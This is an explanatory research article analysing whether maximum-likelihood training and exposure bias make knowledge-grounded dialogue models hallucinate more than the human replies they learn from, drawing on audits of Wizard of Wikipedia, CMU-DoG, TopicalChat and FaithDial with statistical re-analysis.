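# How maximum-likelihood training and exposure bias can amplify hallucination in knowledge-grounded dialogue models

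## What is a knowledge-grounded dialogue model, and when does it hallucinate?

A knowledge-grounded dialogue model is a language model that converses using text or facts its designers supply. For each reply, the model receives the conversation so far and a knowledge snippet, which is the passage or set of facts meant for that reply. A good reply follows on from the conversation and contains nothing that the snippet does not support. These models often produce replies that fit the conversation but include unsupported content, which researchers call hallucination.

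In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) define the task formally: given earlier turns H = (u₁, …, uₙ₋₁) and knowledge K = (k₁, …, kⱼ), the system must produce a reply uₙ that is coherent with H and supported by some non-empty part of K. This task is less constrained than answering questions about a passage. The other speaker may have made a remark instead of asking a question, so many different replies would be acceptable.

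*FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) reprints a conversation about surfing from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of chats between crowdworkers. One speaker wants to learn to surf, is terrified of sharks, and asks whether the other speaker surfs. The snippet for the reply is a single Wikipedia sentence defining surfing as a water sport in which a person rides the forward or deep face of a moving wave, usually towards the shore. The second worker, whose role a model would later take over, answered "I absolutely love to surf", called riding on the forward face of a wave exhilarating, and asked whether there were many sharks nearby. The snippet supports the detail about the wave's forward face but not the love of surfing or the exhilaration, and annotators marked the reply as partly hallucinated.

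The next reply strayed further from its source. According to the new snippet, surfing waves are found mainly in the ocean, with some in lakes and rivers. The worker mentioned a hidden cove nearby with great waves and wrote that suitable waves are found mainly in the Pacific. The cove is invented, or at least private knowledge, and specifying the Pacific made an otherwise supported statement unsupported.

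### The four datasets and the people who wrote them

Models learn this task by imitating replies that people wrote, so the instructions those people received matter a good deal.

For Wizard of Wikipedia, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) paired a "wizard", who could see Wikipedia passages, with an "apprentice", who could not. Before each reply, a search system showed the wizard some passages. The wizard clicked the most relevant sentence, or "no sentence used" (6.2% of the time), and then typed a reply. The dataset contains 22,311 conversations, with topics drawn from a pool of 1,365. Annotators chose the topics by matching Wikipedia pages to first-person sentences from invented character sketches, such as "I recently got a cat". The researchers told wizards not to parrot the passage and to be fun and engaging where possible. Dinan and colleagues observed that the speakers shared both facts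 and personal feelings.

CMU-DoG is a set of 4,112 conversations about 30 films, which Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black (2018) describe in *A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations*. Each film came with four short sections of text adapted from Wikipedia. In about half of the conversations only one worker saw the text and tried to persuade the other to watch the film, or not to. In the rest both workers saw it. The instructions forbade anyone holding the text to use outside knowledge. Yet they also told pairs who shared the text to imagine that they had just watched the film and to show whether they liked it, and a worker could hardly obey both. Zhou and colleagues scored each conversation by its word overlap with the text and rated 1,443 of them low quality because the overlap was so slight. They then trained and tested their models on everything, low-rated conversations included. (Low overlap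 does not prove hallucination, since a faithful paraphrase can also share few words with its source.)

*Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2019) describes about 11,000 conversations across eight broad topics. Workers received reading sets that drew on Wikipedia introductions, "fun facts" from Reddit and, in most configurations, a Washington Post article. Paired workers had either identical or partly different sets, and neither had an assigned role. Workers recorded the source of each message and could choose "Personal Knowledge", so they were allowed to use facts from outside their reading sets.

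OpenDialKG supplies facts instead of prose. Moon, Shah and colleagues (2019) used Freebase, a public database of over a million facts stored as subject, relation and object, such as (Charlie and the Chocolate Factory, written by, Roald Dahl). One worker opened a conversation about a film, book, athlete or singer. The other picked relevant facts from a list and used them in a free-form reply, and the two continued in this way. The pairs worked together to make the dialogue natural and engaging, and they produced 15,673 conversations.

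Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) audited Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*. They argue that workers had little incentive to stay with the snippet, so some ignored it, some used what they already knew, and some adopted a fictional persona. This is an inference from the replies and the collection rules, but the rules make it plausible, because someone who is asked "Do you surf?" and has been told to be engaging will probably talk about surfing in the first person, whatever the snippet contains. Snippet length may also matter. According to the audit, a typical snippet has 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and 300 in TopicalChat, and Dziri and colleagues suggest in their FaithDial paper that people stray more from long passages because these are harder to navigate.

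### Unsupported is not the same as false

In the audit, Dziri and colleagues count a reply as hallucinated if a reader cannot fully verify it from the snippet, "even if it is true in the real world". One of their examples comes from a CMU-DoG conversation about *The Social Network*. The snippet describes how Mark Zuckerberg built a website at Harvard and met the Winklevoss twins. The worker's reply correctly mentions that Justin Timberlake is in the film, but the snippet does not name him, so the reply counts as hallucinated.

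The definition is practical because an annotator can compare a reply with a short passage without doing outside research. However, it counts opinions, feelings and personal experiences as hallucination unless the snippet contains them, so a harmless "I love it" is classified as hallucination along with an invented date. Earlier turns in the conversation do not count as support, so a reply that agrees with another speaker's unsupported claim and repeats it also contains hallucination.

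*Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021), which uses OpenDialKG, divides hallucinations into two types. Extrinsic hallucinations bring in material that matches none of the relevant facts, while intrinsic ones misuse the supplied facts, for example by saying that the novel *Crescendo* wrote its author, Becca Fitzpatrick. Such distinctions can be hard to make in free text. In a pilot for BEGIN, a benchmark of model replies with human labels, Dziri and colleagues tried to separate unsupported statements, contradictions of the snippet and off-topic remarks, but merged all three because the boundaries were too difficult to annotate.

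The published BEGIN scheme has three labels: fully attributable, not attributable and generic. The audit adapts them into five classes, shown below with an example of each from Wizard of Wikipedia.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The snippet supports the whole reply | The snippet describes dragons as legendary creatures in the myths of many cultures. The other speaker wonders where dragons originated. The reply admits to not being sure and repeats the description. |
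| Hallucination | The reader cannot verify the reply from the snippet | The snippet concerns time-travel stories that change history. The reply names a Harry Potter story as the speaker's favourite version of time travel. |
| Partial hallucination | The snippet supports only part of the reply | The snippet lists the emotional states that love covers. The reply agrees with the other speaker that romance is portrayed as unattainable, then restates the snippet. |
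| Generic | The reply is too vague to convey any fact | "Are you a fan of hard rock?" |
| Uncooperative | The snippet supports the reply, but the reply does not fit the conversation | The other speaker cannot find a job and asks what the wizard does. The reply recites a definition of marketing. |

The audit's overall hallucination rate is the sum of full and partial hallucination. The audit counts uncooperative replies as faithful, so a model could score well by reciting its snippet instead of engaging with the conversation.

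Faithfulness also has a strict logical definition, which Dziri and colleagues set out for FaithDial. A reply is faithful if it follows from some non-empty part of the knowledge, meaning that the reply must be true if that part is true. They are a little more lenient in practice. In their corrected version of the surfing reply, the wizard explains that it is a virtual bot and cannot surf, which no sentence about waves entails. They allow this because they want a bot to admit what it is and what it does not know.

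The annotators in the audit also labelled what each reply does in the conversation, using a linguistic scheme of speech acts. Much of the hallucination in the datasets occurs in two of these acts, disclosure and edification. Disclosure reveals the speaker's opinions, experiences, thoughts or feelings, as in "I absolutely love to surf". Edification conveys information that is in principle objective, whether true or false, as in the claim about Pacific waves. Both kinds of reply can also be faithful. Most entailed replies are edification, and the dragon reply in the table is a disclosure that its snippet supports.

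### How a model produces a reply

The generative models in this literature build a reply one word at a time. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are often pieces of words.) Let x stand for everything the model has before it begins, namely the snippet and the earlier turns. From x the model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary as the first word of the reply. A decoding method then picks one, for instance by taking the likeliest word or by drawing at random according to the probabilities. The model takes that word as further input, computes new probabilities for the second word, and continues until it reaches an end marker. The probability of a whole reply y is the product of the probabilities of its words:

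p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the word at position t, and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ are the words before it.

Training adjusts the model so that the replies people wrote, the gold replies, become as probable as possible. This is maximum-likelihood training. With g₁, g₂ and so on for the words of the gold reply, the quantity to minimise is

L = −∑ₜ log p(gₜ | x, g₁ … gₜ₋₁)

Suppose a gold reply is "I love surfing", and the model gives its three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 (invented figures). The whole reply then has probability 0.08. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.22, or about 2.5. Most of it comes from "love", so training will push hardest to raise that word's probability, although no snippet about waves supports it.

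Dinan and colleagues trained their generative models on this loss. In one version they added a second term that rewarded the model for selecting the same Wikipedia sentence as the human wizard. Neither term measures whether the reply keeps to that sentence.

The formula for L conditions each word on the gold words before it, a practice called teacher forcing. At test time there is no gold reply, so the model conditions each word on the words it has already generated. This mismatch between training and testing is called exposure bias.

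### Two senses of "history"

Papers on this subject use the word "history" to mean either the earlier words of the reply in progress (y₁ … yₜ₋₁ in the formula) or the earlier turns of the conversation, which are part of x. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues define conversation history as all previous turns joined into one string.

In training, people wrote both the earlier turns of the conversation and the earlier words of the reply. When researchers test a model by having it write the next reply in a conversation from a dataset, as in the audit, the earlier turns are still human and only the earlier words of the reply are the model's own. In a live chat, the model's previous replies also become part of the conversation, so any hallucination in them enters x. Results with one kind of history therefore may not hold for the other. Many models also receive little of the conversation. Gopalakrishnan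 and colleagues got the best results when their model received only the last 32 tokens, less than two average messages, and the GPT-2 model in the audit received at most three earlier turns.

### Copied or added

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The audit used a version trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. Given a question about cinematography, this version generated a claim that it was studying the subject and had practised photography for over 15 years. The reply resembles the surfing wizard's, and imitation would be enough to explain it.

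Another example, from BEGIN, is harder to explain that way. DoHA, a model designed for conversations about documents, was trained on TopicalChat. Its snippet listed Ringo Starr and George Carlin as narrators of *Thomas the Tank Engine* and separately gave the number of *Pokémon* episodes. The model's reply described Starr as the creator of *Pokémon* and Carlin as its director. A worker with the same reading set probably wouldn't have written that.

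These two examples illustrate two possible sources of hallucination, but they are not enough to establish where it comes from. A model may reproduce the kind of unsupported content found in its training data (inherited hallucination) or produce more of its own (added hallucination). In the audit, Dziri and colleagues found hallucination in over 60% of the human replies, and most of the models hallucinated at an even higher rate. They suggested that maximum-likelihood training, exposure bias, decoding methods and biases from earlier training on internet text might each contribute, but tested none of the four. It remains unclear how much of a model's hallucination comes from its training data and what causes the rest.

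## Do these models hallucinate more than the human replies they learn from?

In the 2022 audit, most models hallucinated more often than the human replies they learned from, although half of the reported increases are small enough to be chance. In later ratings, a different model hallucinated less often than the people it had learned from. When researchers cleaned its training data, its rate fell by more than half but was then about four times the rate in the cleaned data.

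### Two linguists and three models

For the audit, Dziri and colleagues asked two students with a background in linguistics to label 200 human replies from each of Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. They then labelled 200 replies per dataset from each of three models: GPT-2, DoHA, and CTRL, which was trained to stay close to the snippet. The students agreed well with each other. Their labels for the human replies scored between 0.83 and 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

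Each model learned from the human replies in one dataset, then wrote replies to conversations from that dataset's test split. All three used nucleus sampling with p = 0.6, which means they drew each word at random from the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities sum to at least 0.6.

The table gives the overall hallucination rate, with each model's difference from the human replies in points.

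| Dataset | Gold replies | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% (+19.2) | 68.5% (+6.5) | 36.0% (−26.0) |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% (+15.0) | 72.5% (+6.0) | 67.0% (+0.5) |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% (+15.1) | 78.0% (+14.1) | 65.2% (+1.3) |

Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models amplify hallucination, except for CTRL on Wizard of Wikipedia. The models did hallucinate more than the human replies in eight of the nine comparisons, but 200 replies is a small sample, and the audit gives no error margins.

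If a share r of n replies is hallucinated, the standard error of that share is √(r(1 − r)/n). For the Wizard of Wikipedia gold replies this is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or 3.4 points, and for GPT-2's replies it is 2.8 points. The standard error of the difference between them is √(3.4² + 2.8²), about 4.4 points. GPT-2's excess of 19.2 points is therefore more than four standard errors above zero, and the 95% interval runs from about 11 to 28 points. (Some of the published percentages fit 197 replies better than 200, which makes no practical difference.)

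The other eight differences have standard errors between 4 and 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for excesses of about 9 points or more. GPT-2's excess is that large on all three datasets, and DoHA's is on TopicalChat. These four excesses also exceed a stricter threshold that accounts for the audit's nine comparisons. Chance could plausibly explain DoHA's smaller excesses on the other two datasets, and CTRL's excesses of 0.5 and 1.3 points are negligible.

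DoHA's hallucination rate was about 6 percentage points above the human rate on both Wizard of Wikipedia and CMU-DoG. The average of the two differences is 1.9 standard errors above zero, which is just short of the usual threshold for significance but doesn't show that DoHA matched the human rate. An audit would need roughly 900 human replies and 900 DoHA replies to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

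### Other reasons the gap might be wrong

The gold replies also came from the training split of each dataset, while the model replies came from the test split. Using the training split makes sense because amplification is a comparison with the training data, but a difference between the two sets of conversations could be mistaken for a difference between people and models. For example, if speakers in the test split asked more personal questions, people would have hallucinated more there too. The linguists could have removed this doubt by also labelling the human replies to the test conversations.

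The comparison also depends on who rates the human replies. Dziri and colleagues had four crowdworkers label another 4,000 gold replies from the Wizard of Wikipedia training split, and they put the hallucination rate at 74.4% instead of 62.0%. Compared with the higher rate, GPT-2's rate is 6.8 points above that of the human replies rather than 19.2, and DoHA's is 5.9 points below it.

Dziri and colleagues treat the second figure as confirmation on a larger sample that hallucination is common. They are right that it is common, but two random samples from the same training split would rarely differ by 12.4 points (about 3.5 standard errors) by chance, so the two groups of raters probably applied different standards. The crowdworkers answered a series of yes/no questions, and the first asked whether the reply contained any unsupported information, such as facts, opinions or feelings. That question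 may have drawn their attention to small additions that the linguists let pass.

If the crowdworkers were stricter than the linguists, they would probably have given GPT-2 a higher rate too. Subtracting the crowdworkers' 74.4% for human replies from the linguists' 81.2% for GPT-2 mixes two standards and is likely to understate GPT-2's excess. Comparing the linguists' ratings of both is fairer. Still, changing the raters shifted the human rate by twice DoHA's entire excess on the same dataset, so comparisons across papers, where the raters always differ, need a wide margin of error.

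BEGIN, the benchmark of labelled model replies, partly supports the claim that models hallucinate more than humans, using different annotators. Dziri and colleagues collected 12,288 replies for it from GPT-2, DoHA, T5 (a general-purpose language model from Google) and a T5-based version of CTRL, all trained on the same three datasets. Three annotators judged each reply. About 70% of the replies contained unsupported content, but only 30.8% of CTRL's did. If the four models contributed about equally, the other three averaged around 83%, which is above every estimate of the human rate. However, these annotators rated no human replies, and the models sampled with p = 0.9, which allows less likely words than the audit's 0.6.

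### Replies that abandon the snippet

The overall rate counts a reply with one unsupported remark the same as a reply that is entirely invented. Separating the two gives a different result for Wizard of Wikipedia.

| Source of replies | Full hallucination | Partial hallucination | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human wizards | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% |
| GPT-2 | 66.0% | 15.2% | 81.2% |
| DoHA | 39.6% | 28.9% | 68.5% |
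| CTRL | 31.0% | 5.0% | 36.0% |

Human wizards usually mixed supported and unsupported content, as in the reply that mentioned the forward face of a wave while declaring a love of surfing. Most of GPT-2's replies contained nothing from the snippet. The overall hallucination rate rose by 19.2 points, although Dziri and colleagues' text describes this as the rise in full hallucination. Full hallucination rose by 46.3 points, to more than three times the human rate.

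DoHA hallucinated modestly more than the wizards overall on this dataset, but its rate of full hallucination was double theirs, a gap of 4.5 standard errors. CTRL's overall rate was low because it wrote very few mixed replies, but it too produced more fully hallucinated replies than the wizards did (31.0% against 19.7%, or 2.6 standard errors).

The other datasets leave less room for such a shift because many of their human replies were already fully hallucinated (61.4% in CMU-DoG and 46.8% in TopicalChat). GPT-2's rates were higher, at 75.5% and 70.5%. DoHA and CTRL both had a rate of 62.5% on CMU-DoG, close to the human rate.

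Much of the extra hallucination was disclosure (opinions, feelings and personal experience), which also accounted for more than half of the human hallucination in all three datasets, from 50.9% in Wizard of Wikipedia to 61.5% in TopicalChat. GPT-2 and DoHA relied on disclosure even more than the human speakers did. In the audit's example, from a CMU-DoG conversation about *Mean Girls*, the other speaker praises the actress Rachel McAdams. GPT-2 called the film a classic, an unsupported opinion of the kind the human speakers often offered. DoHA agreed that McAdams was great and added that she was better than Mark Waters, whom the snippet names as the director.

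Dziri and colleagues take the figures to suggest that hallucination is easier to learn than faithful use of a snippet. But a model that had failed to use the snippet would produce similar numbers, because it could still chat fluently about films or photography. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations, since each model learned from only one version of each dataset, and most of the replies in every version were hallucinated.

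### The same conversations, rewritten

FaithDial allows a better test because it changes the training replies but keeps most of the conversations and snippets. Dziri and colleagues built it by hiring crowdworkers to correct replies in part of Wizard of Wikipedia. The researchers chose conversations that the apprentice had started and discarded those in which the wizard relied on personal knowledge instead of a passage.

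Ten workers, who had passed a 20-question test, labelled each wizard reply and edited it if necessary. They replaced unsupported content with paraphrased content from the snippet, and the researchers used automatic checks to stop them from copying. When the snippet didn't answer the apprentice's question, the workers said so in the new reply and offered something relevant from the snippet. Nearly half of a sample of 45 finished conversations included such a question. Workers also added facts to vague replies and rewrote supported replies that didn't address what the apprentice had said. If the apprentice's next remark no longer made sense after an edit, they changed that remark too.

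The workers edited 84.7% of the wizard replies and 28.1% of the apprentice's turns across 5,649 conversations. They labeled 71.4% of the original wizard replies as containing hallucination. Three new workers then judged 500 of the edited replies and, by majority vote, found hallucination in 5.6% of them.

Dziri and colleagues trained T5 and several other models on the original replies and on the rewritten ones. They measured hallucination with human raters, who judged 200 replies from each version of T5 on each test set, and with a "critic", an automatic classifier that labels a reply as faithful or unfaithful to its snippet. The table shows both sets of results for plain T5. The second column gives the hallucination rate in the human replies that T5 learned from, which for CMU-DoG and TopicalChat comes from the audit.

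| T5 trained on | Rate in training replies | Tested on | T5's rate, human raters | T5's rate, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 71.4% | Wizard of Wikipedia | 48.0% | 57.9% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 71.4% | FaithDial | 55.8% | 46.5% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | CMU-DoG | 68.4% | 95.5% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | TopicalChat | 71.4% | 95.0% |
| FaithDial | 5.6% | FaithDial | 23.2% | 4.3% |
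| FaithDial | 5.6% | Wizard of Wikipedia | 24.2% | 7.7% |
| FaithDial | 5.6% | CMU-DoG | 48.4% | 21.8% |
| FaithDial | 5.6% | TopicalChat | 41.0% | 59.3% |

According to the human raters, T5 did not amplify hallucination when it learned from Wizard of Wikipedia. Its hallucination rate on that dataset's test set was 48.0%, which is 23 points below the crowdworkers' estimate for the training replies and also below the linguists' estimate of 62.0%. Its rate on FaithDial's test set, 55.8%, was also below both estimates, but the difference from the linguists' estimate could be due to chance. On CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, T5 exceeded the human rate by 1.9 and 7.5 points, respectively, but both differences could be due to chance.

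So GPT-2 amplified the hallucination in Wizard of Wikipedia and T5 apparently did not, even though both models learned from the same dataset, sampled with p = 0.6 and received at most three earlier turns. Different people rated the two models, which might explain part of the contrast. It can't easily explain all of it, because the critic also detected more hallucination in GPT-2's replies on FaithDial's test set (60.1% against 46.5%). T5's replies also shared more words with the snippet, scoring 61.7 out of 100 for word overlap against GPT-2's 47.7. A model that borrows more of the snippet's wording has less room to talk about itself, but the link between overlap and hallucination here is only a correlation between two models that differ in many other ways.

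The FaithDial results reverse the pattern. T5 trained on the rewritten replies hallucinated far less often than T5 trained on the originals, but its rate of 23.2% was still about four times that of the people who wrote its training data. The difference is 17.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.2.

### Inherited and added hallucination

A little algebra shows why the same model can look better than its data in one case and much worse in the other. Let d be the hallucination rate in the training replies and m the rate in the model's own replies. The model's rate is the sum of its inherited part i and its added part a:

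m = i + a

Neither part can be observed directly. But if a model reproduces a human habit no more often than people displayed it, then i is at most d, and a must be at least m − d.

For T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, m − d is 48.0 − 71.4, which is negative, so we can't use it to tell whether T5 adds hallucinations of its own. T5 could have inherited all of its hallucinations from the human replies. It could also have learned to reproduce only some of the human hallucinations, for instance because asides about a wizard's own life are hard to predict from a snippet, and added many of its own.

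For FaithDial, d is only 5.6 points, so the added part must be at least 23.2 − 5.6 = 17.6 points, about three quarters of all the hallucination T5 produced after training on that data.

The assumption that i is at most d can fail when the base rate is high. Suppose a model has learned exactly how often people hallucinate, 62% of the time in every conversation, but always gives the more common kind of reply. It would hallucinate 100% of the time, 38 points more than people do, although it had learned only the human habit. Trained on data with a base rate of 5.6%, the same model would never hallucinate. Real models choose words rather than kinds of reply, so the effect would be less extreme in practice. But nucleus sampling with p = 0.6 discards less likely words, and a preference for what is common could strengthen a majority habit. Some of GPT-2's excess in the audit might therefore be exaggerated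 imitation. This does not explain T5's excess on FaithDial, where the same preference should have lowered the rate.

The FaithDial experiment also allows an estimate of how much of a model's hallucination comes from its training replies, without relying on the hallucination rate in those replies. On the same test set and with the same rating procedure, T5 had a hallucination rate of 55.8% when trained on the original replies and 23.2% when trained on the rewritten ones. That is a drop of 32.6 points, or 58%. On the Wizard of Wikipedia test set, the rate fell by 23.8 points, about half. Roughly half of T5's hallucination, or a little more, seems to come from the replies it imitated.

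This estimate also has a weakness, because the editors changed more than the faithfulness of the replies. They had to paraphrase, and they wrote as a bot. They also repaired only part of the training split, which left FaithDial about a third the size of the original, and a smaller training set might by itself lead a model to add more hallucination. However, there is some evidence that size is not the main cause. T5 trained first on the heavily hallucinated Wizard of Wikipedia and then on FaithDial hallucinated in 20.9% of its replies, close to the 23.2% it reached with FaithDial alone.

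T5 trained on FaithDial hallucinated more on datasets it had not trained on, in 48.4% of its replies on CMU-DoG and 41.0% on TopicalChat. It did better than versions of T5 trained on those datasets, but only 5.6% of its training replies were hallucinated, so very little of its hallucination can be inherited. The snippets in CMU-DoG and TopicalChat are much longer and include movie reviews and Reddit facts, unlike anything in its dialogue training. The amount of added hallucination evidently depends on the test conversations as well as on the model.

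### How far the ratings can be compared

The 17.6-point excess is the difference between two human ratings that followed different procedures. For the training data, three workers judged edited replies using the same classes as the audit. For T5's replies, Dziri and colleagues used a two-stage method from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021).

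In the first stage of that method, raters see the reply and the conversation but not the source, and decide whether they can tell what the reply means. If they can, they see the source and decide whether it supports all of the information in the reply. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at first, because raters who can see it tend to use it to fill in what a vague reply leaves out. They had five raters judge each reply, took the majority answer, and reported support as a share of the replies that raters had understood.

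For FaithDial, three raters scored each reply and classified unsupported replies as hallucinated or generic. The audit, by contrast, had no first stage, and its linguists could see the snippet from the start.

The extra stage can't explain much of the excess. Raters could interpret 94.4% of the replies from T5 trained on FaithDial. Even if the 23.2% hallucination rate covers only those replies, the rate over all replies would be about 22% if none of the uninterpretable ones count as hallucinated and about 28% if they all do.

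Differences in raters' strictness are a more serious worry. The audit's two groups of raters differed by 12 points on the same kind of human reply. A gap that large would account for most of the 17.6 points, but only if T5's raters were stricter than the people who checked the rewritten data. Any extra strictness probably didn't come from penalising remarks such as "I am a bot", which FaithDial permits without support from the snippet. Dziri and colleagues print a reply in which a version of T5 is described as a bot and therefore not a paramedic, and they label it faithful. T5 very likely does add hallucination when it learns from clean data, but the figure of four times the human rate is less certain than it looks. Having the same raters judge human and model replies in one shuffled batch would settle the question.

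### When a classifier does the counting

The conclusion about FaithDial depends heavily on whether the critic or human raters judge the responses. For T5 trained and tested on FaithDial, the critic reported a hallucination rate of 4.3%, while the human raters found 23.2%. If the critic were right, T5 would be slightly more faithful than its training data.

The critic's error varies. On CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, it overestimated the hallucination of models trained on those datasets by 24 to 27 points. But on each of the four test sets, T5 hallucinated less when trained on FaithDial, according to both the critic and the human raters. The critic is therefore somewhat useful for deciding which of two training sets is better. Finding out whether a model hallucinates more than its data requires accurate rates, which the critic doesn't reliably provide.

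The critic's training may explain this. Dziri and colleagues trained it on about 34,000 replies. The 14,000 unfaithful ones were all original Wizard of Wikipedia replies, while the faithful ones were a mix of original replies supported by the snippet and replies written by the editors. A classifier can do well on this data partly by recognising how the editors write. T5 trained on FaithDial learned to write like the editors too, so the critic may have judged some of its replies faithful because of their style. Nobody appears to have tested this conjecture, and it doesn't fit every result. On TopicalChat, the critic overestimated hallucination for the FaithDial-trained model as well, reporting 59.3% where the human raters found 41.0%.

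Dziri and colleagues used BEGIN's labelled replies to test eight automatic measures of faithfulness, including word overlap, similarity of meaning, and a method that generates questions about a reply and looks for the answers in the snippet. When they grouped replies by how much each one copied, unsupported replies that copied long stretches of the snippet scored higher on average than faithful replies that paraphrased it. Classifiers had the same problem. The measures also did worse on long snippets, giving supported and unsupported replies almost the same scores on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. That study didn't include the FaithDial critic, but a similar weakness would explain why the critic flagged 95% of the replies on those two datasets. When Dziri and colleagues tested the critic on BEGIN's replies, its accuracy was 71.6%, down from 86.5% on data like its training set.

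GPT-2's results on FaithDial are harder to use for this reason. The critic classified 60.1% of GPT-2's responses as hallucinated after training on Wizard of Wikipedia and 5.8% after training on FaithDial, but no human raters scored either version. GPT-2 was the clearest case of amplification in the audit, but we don't know how much hallucination it adds when its training data is clean.

Automatic scoring has since produced even lower figures. In *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, Pandya (2026) trained six models with up to 7 billion parameters to cite numbered passages in their replies, in English and Hindi. Three of them scored 0.0% hallucination on a measure based on automatic tests of whether one text follows from another. Pandya says the approach still needs human evaluation, and given the critic's record on FaithDial, a score of zero is not yet good evidence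 that the models never hallucinate.

### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated the audit's comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is a human evaluation in *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), a set of 110 conversations whose answers must come from retrieved passages. The passages come from Wikipedia, government websites, technical documentation and material on personal finance.

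Paid annotators wrote the reference answers by questioning a live system built on the language model Mixtral 8x7B and correcting its answers as they went, which they did in 92% of the turns. Katsis and colleagues then compared the finished answers with new ones from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, two large models released in 2024. Three annotators judged each set of answers in random order, without knowing which came from where. Neither the audit nor FaithDial mixed human and model answers in this way.

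The reference answers scored 3.8 for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 4, while GPT-4o and Llama both scored 3.5, over 152 questions that the passages answered at least in part. The models came much closer to the references on other qualities, such as naturalness, where the references and GPT-4o scored 4.0 and Llama scored 3.9. Llama also tended to answer the few questions in the evaluation that the passages could not answer.

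The result suggests that much larger models still fall somewhat short of carefully checked human work. It does not measure amplification, because neither model learned from these reference answers. The scale is also hard to convert into a hallucination rate, because an average of 3.5 could mean small lapses in many answers or serious ones in a few. Katsis and colleagues were more lenient than the audit in one respect, since they counted an answer as faithful if either the passages or earlier turns supported it.

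## What does maximum-likelihood training teach when the human replies are unsupported?

Maximum-likelihood training teaches a model to write unsupported replies about as often as the people in its training data did. A perfect learner would match that rate, so the training loss alone does not explain why some models hallucinate more than the people they imitate. But the loss does little to prevent this, because it barely penalizes a model for giving some probability to unsupported replies that people would not have written.

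### The loss as a distance from human replies

Let h(y | x) be the probability that a person writes reply y in context x, and p(y | x) the model's probability for the same reply. Averaged over many human replies, the loss in context x splits into two parts:

−∑ᵧ h(y | x) log p(y | x) = H(h) + KL(h ‖ p)

The entropy H(h) measures how varied the human replies are. Training cannot change it, so minimising the loss means minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(h ‖ p) = ∑ᵧ h(y | x) log [h(y | x) / p(y | x)]. This divergence is zero when the model's probabilities equal the human ones and positive otherwise. Researchers call it the forward KL divergence because it averages over the human replies rather than the model's.

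Suppose ten people reply to the same message, given the same snippet, and six of their replies are unsupported. If we count only the choice between supported and unsupported replies, the model with the lowest average loss gives unsupported replies a total probability of 0.6. Its loss is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or 0.67 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A far more faithful model that gave them a probability of 0.01 would have a loss of −0.6 ln 0.01 − 0.4 ln 0.99, or 2.77 nats. This is about four times as high, so further training would push the faithful model towards hallucination.

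Maximum-likelihood training penalizes a model much less for giving probability to unsupported replies that people didn't write than for giving almost none to those they did. If all ten people gave supported replies and the model gave unsupported ones a probability of 0.2, its loss would be −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats. The unsupported replies would raise the loss only by taking probability away from the supported ones, because the loss is computed from the replies people gave. If two of the ten human replies were unsupported and the model gave that kind a probability of one in a million, the loss would be 2.76 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.50. At a probability of zero, it would be infinite.

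This imbalance may help to explain why T5 hallucinated in 23.2% of its replies after learning from FaithDial, where the rate was only 5.6%. If its probabilities were wrong by the same amount, the error would cost about 0.12 nats per reply. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, measured an average loss of 20.5 for news headlines that the article fully supported, and a dialogue reply is usually longer than a headline. Removing all of T5's excess would probably have lowered its loss by less than 1%. (T5 sampled only from its likelier words, so this is a rough estimate.)

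### Why a perfect learner would not amplify

A perfect learner would bring the divergence to zero in every context. If it then sampled from its full distribution, it would hallucinate exactly as often as people do, which is six times in ten in the example. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that matched the distribution of error-free training text would make no errors, but that learning to match it would take a prohibitive amount of data.

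Maximum-likelihood training can bring a model's hallucination rate to the rate in its data, even if the model is imperfect in other ways. To see why, we can multiply the model's probability for each reply in some set by a factor s, then rescale so that the probabilities in each context still sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s equals the model's average probability for the set minus the share of human replies in the set. Kalai and colleagues use this calculation for replies above a certain probability, but it works for any set. For the set of unsupported replies, the slope is m − d, where m is the model's hallucination rate and d is the rate in its data. If the model hallucinated 80% of the time and people 60%, the slope would be 0.2, and a slightly smaller s would lower the loss. If training could adjust s, it would stop changing it only when the two rates matched.

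To make that adjustment, however, the model must distinguish supported replies from unsupported ones. Remarks about the speaker's own life are easy to recognise, so a model can learn how often to make them. It is harder to recognise an error like DoHA's claim that Ringo Starr created *Pokémon*, when he narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine*. If a model cannot use its snippet to distinguish the false claim from the true one, it cannot produce the false claim less often without also producing the true one less often.

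The calculation also assumes that the model samples from its full distribution in contexts like those in its training data. The 2022 audit used nucleus sampling and test conversations, so its results do not contradict the theory.

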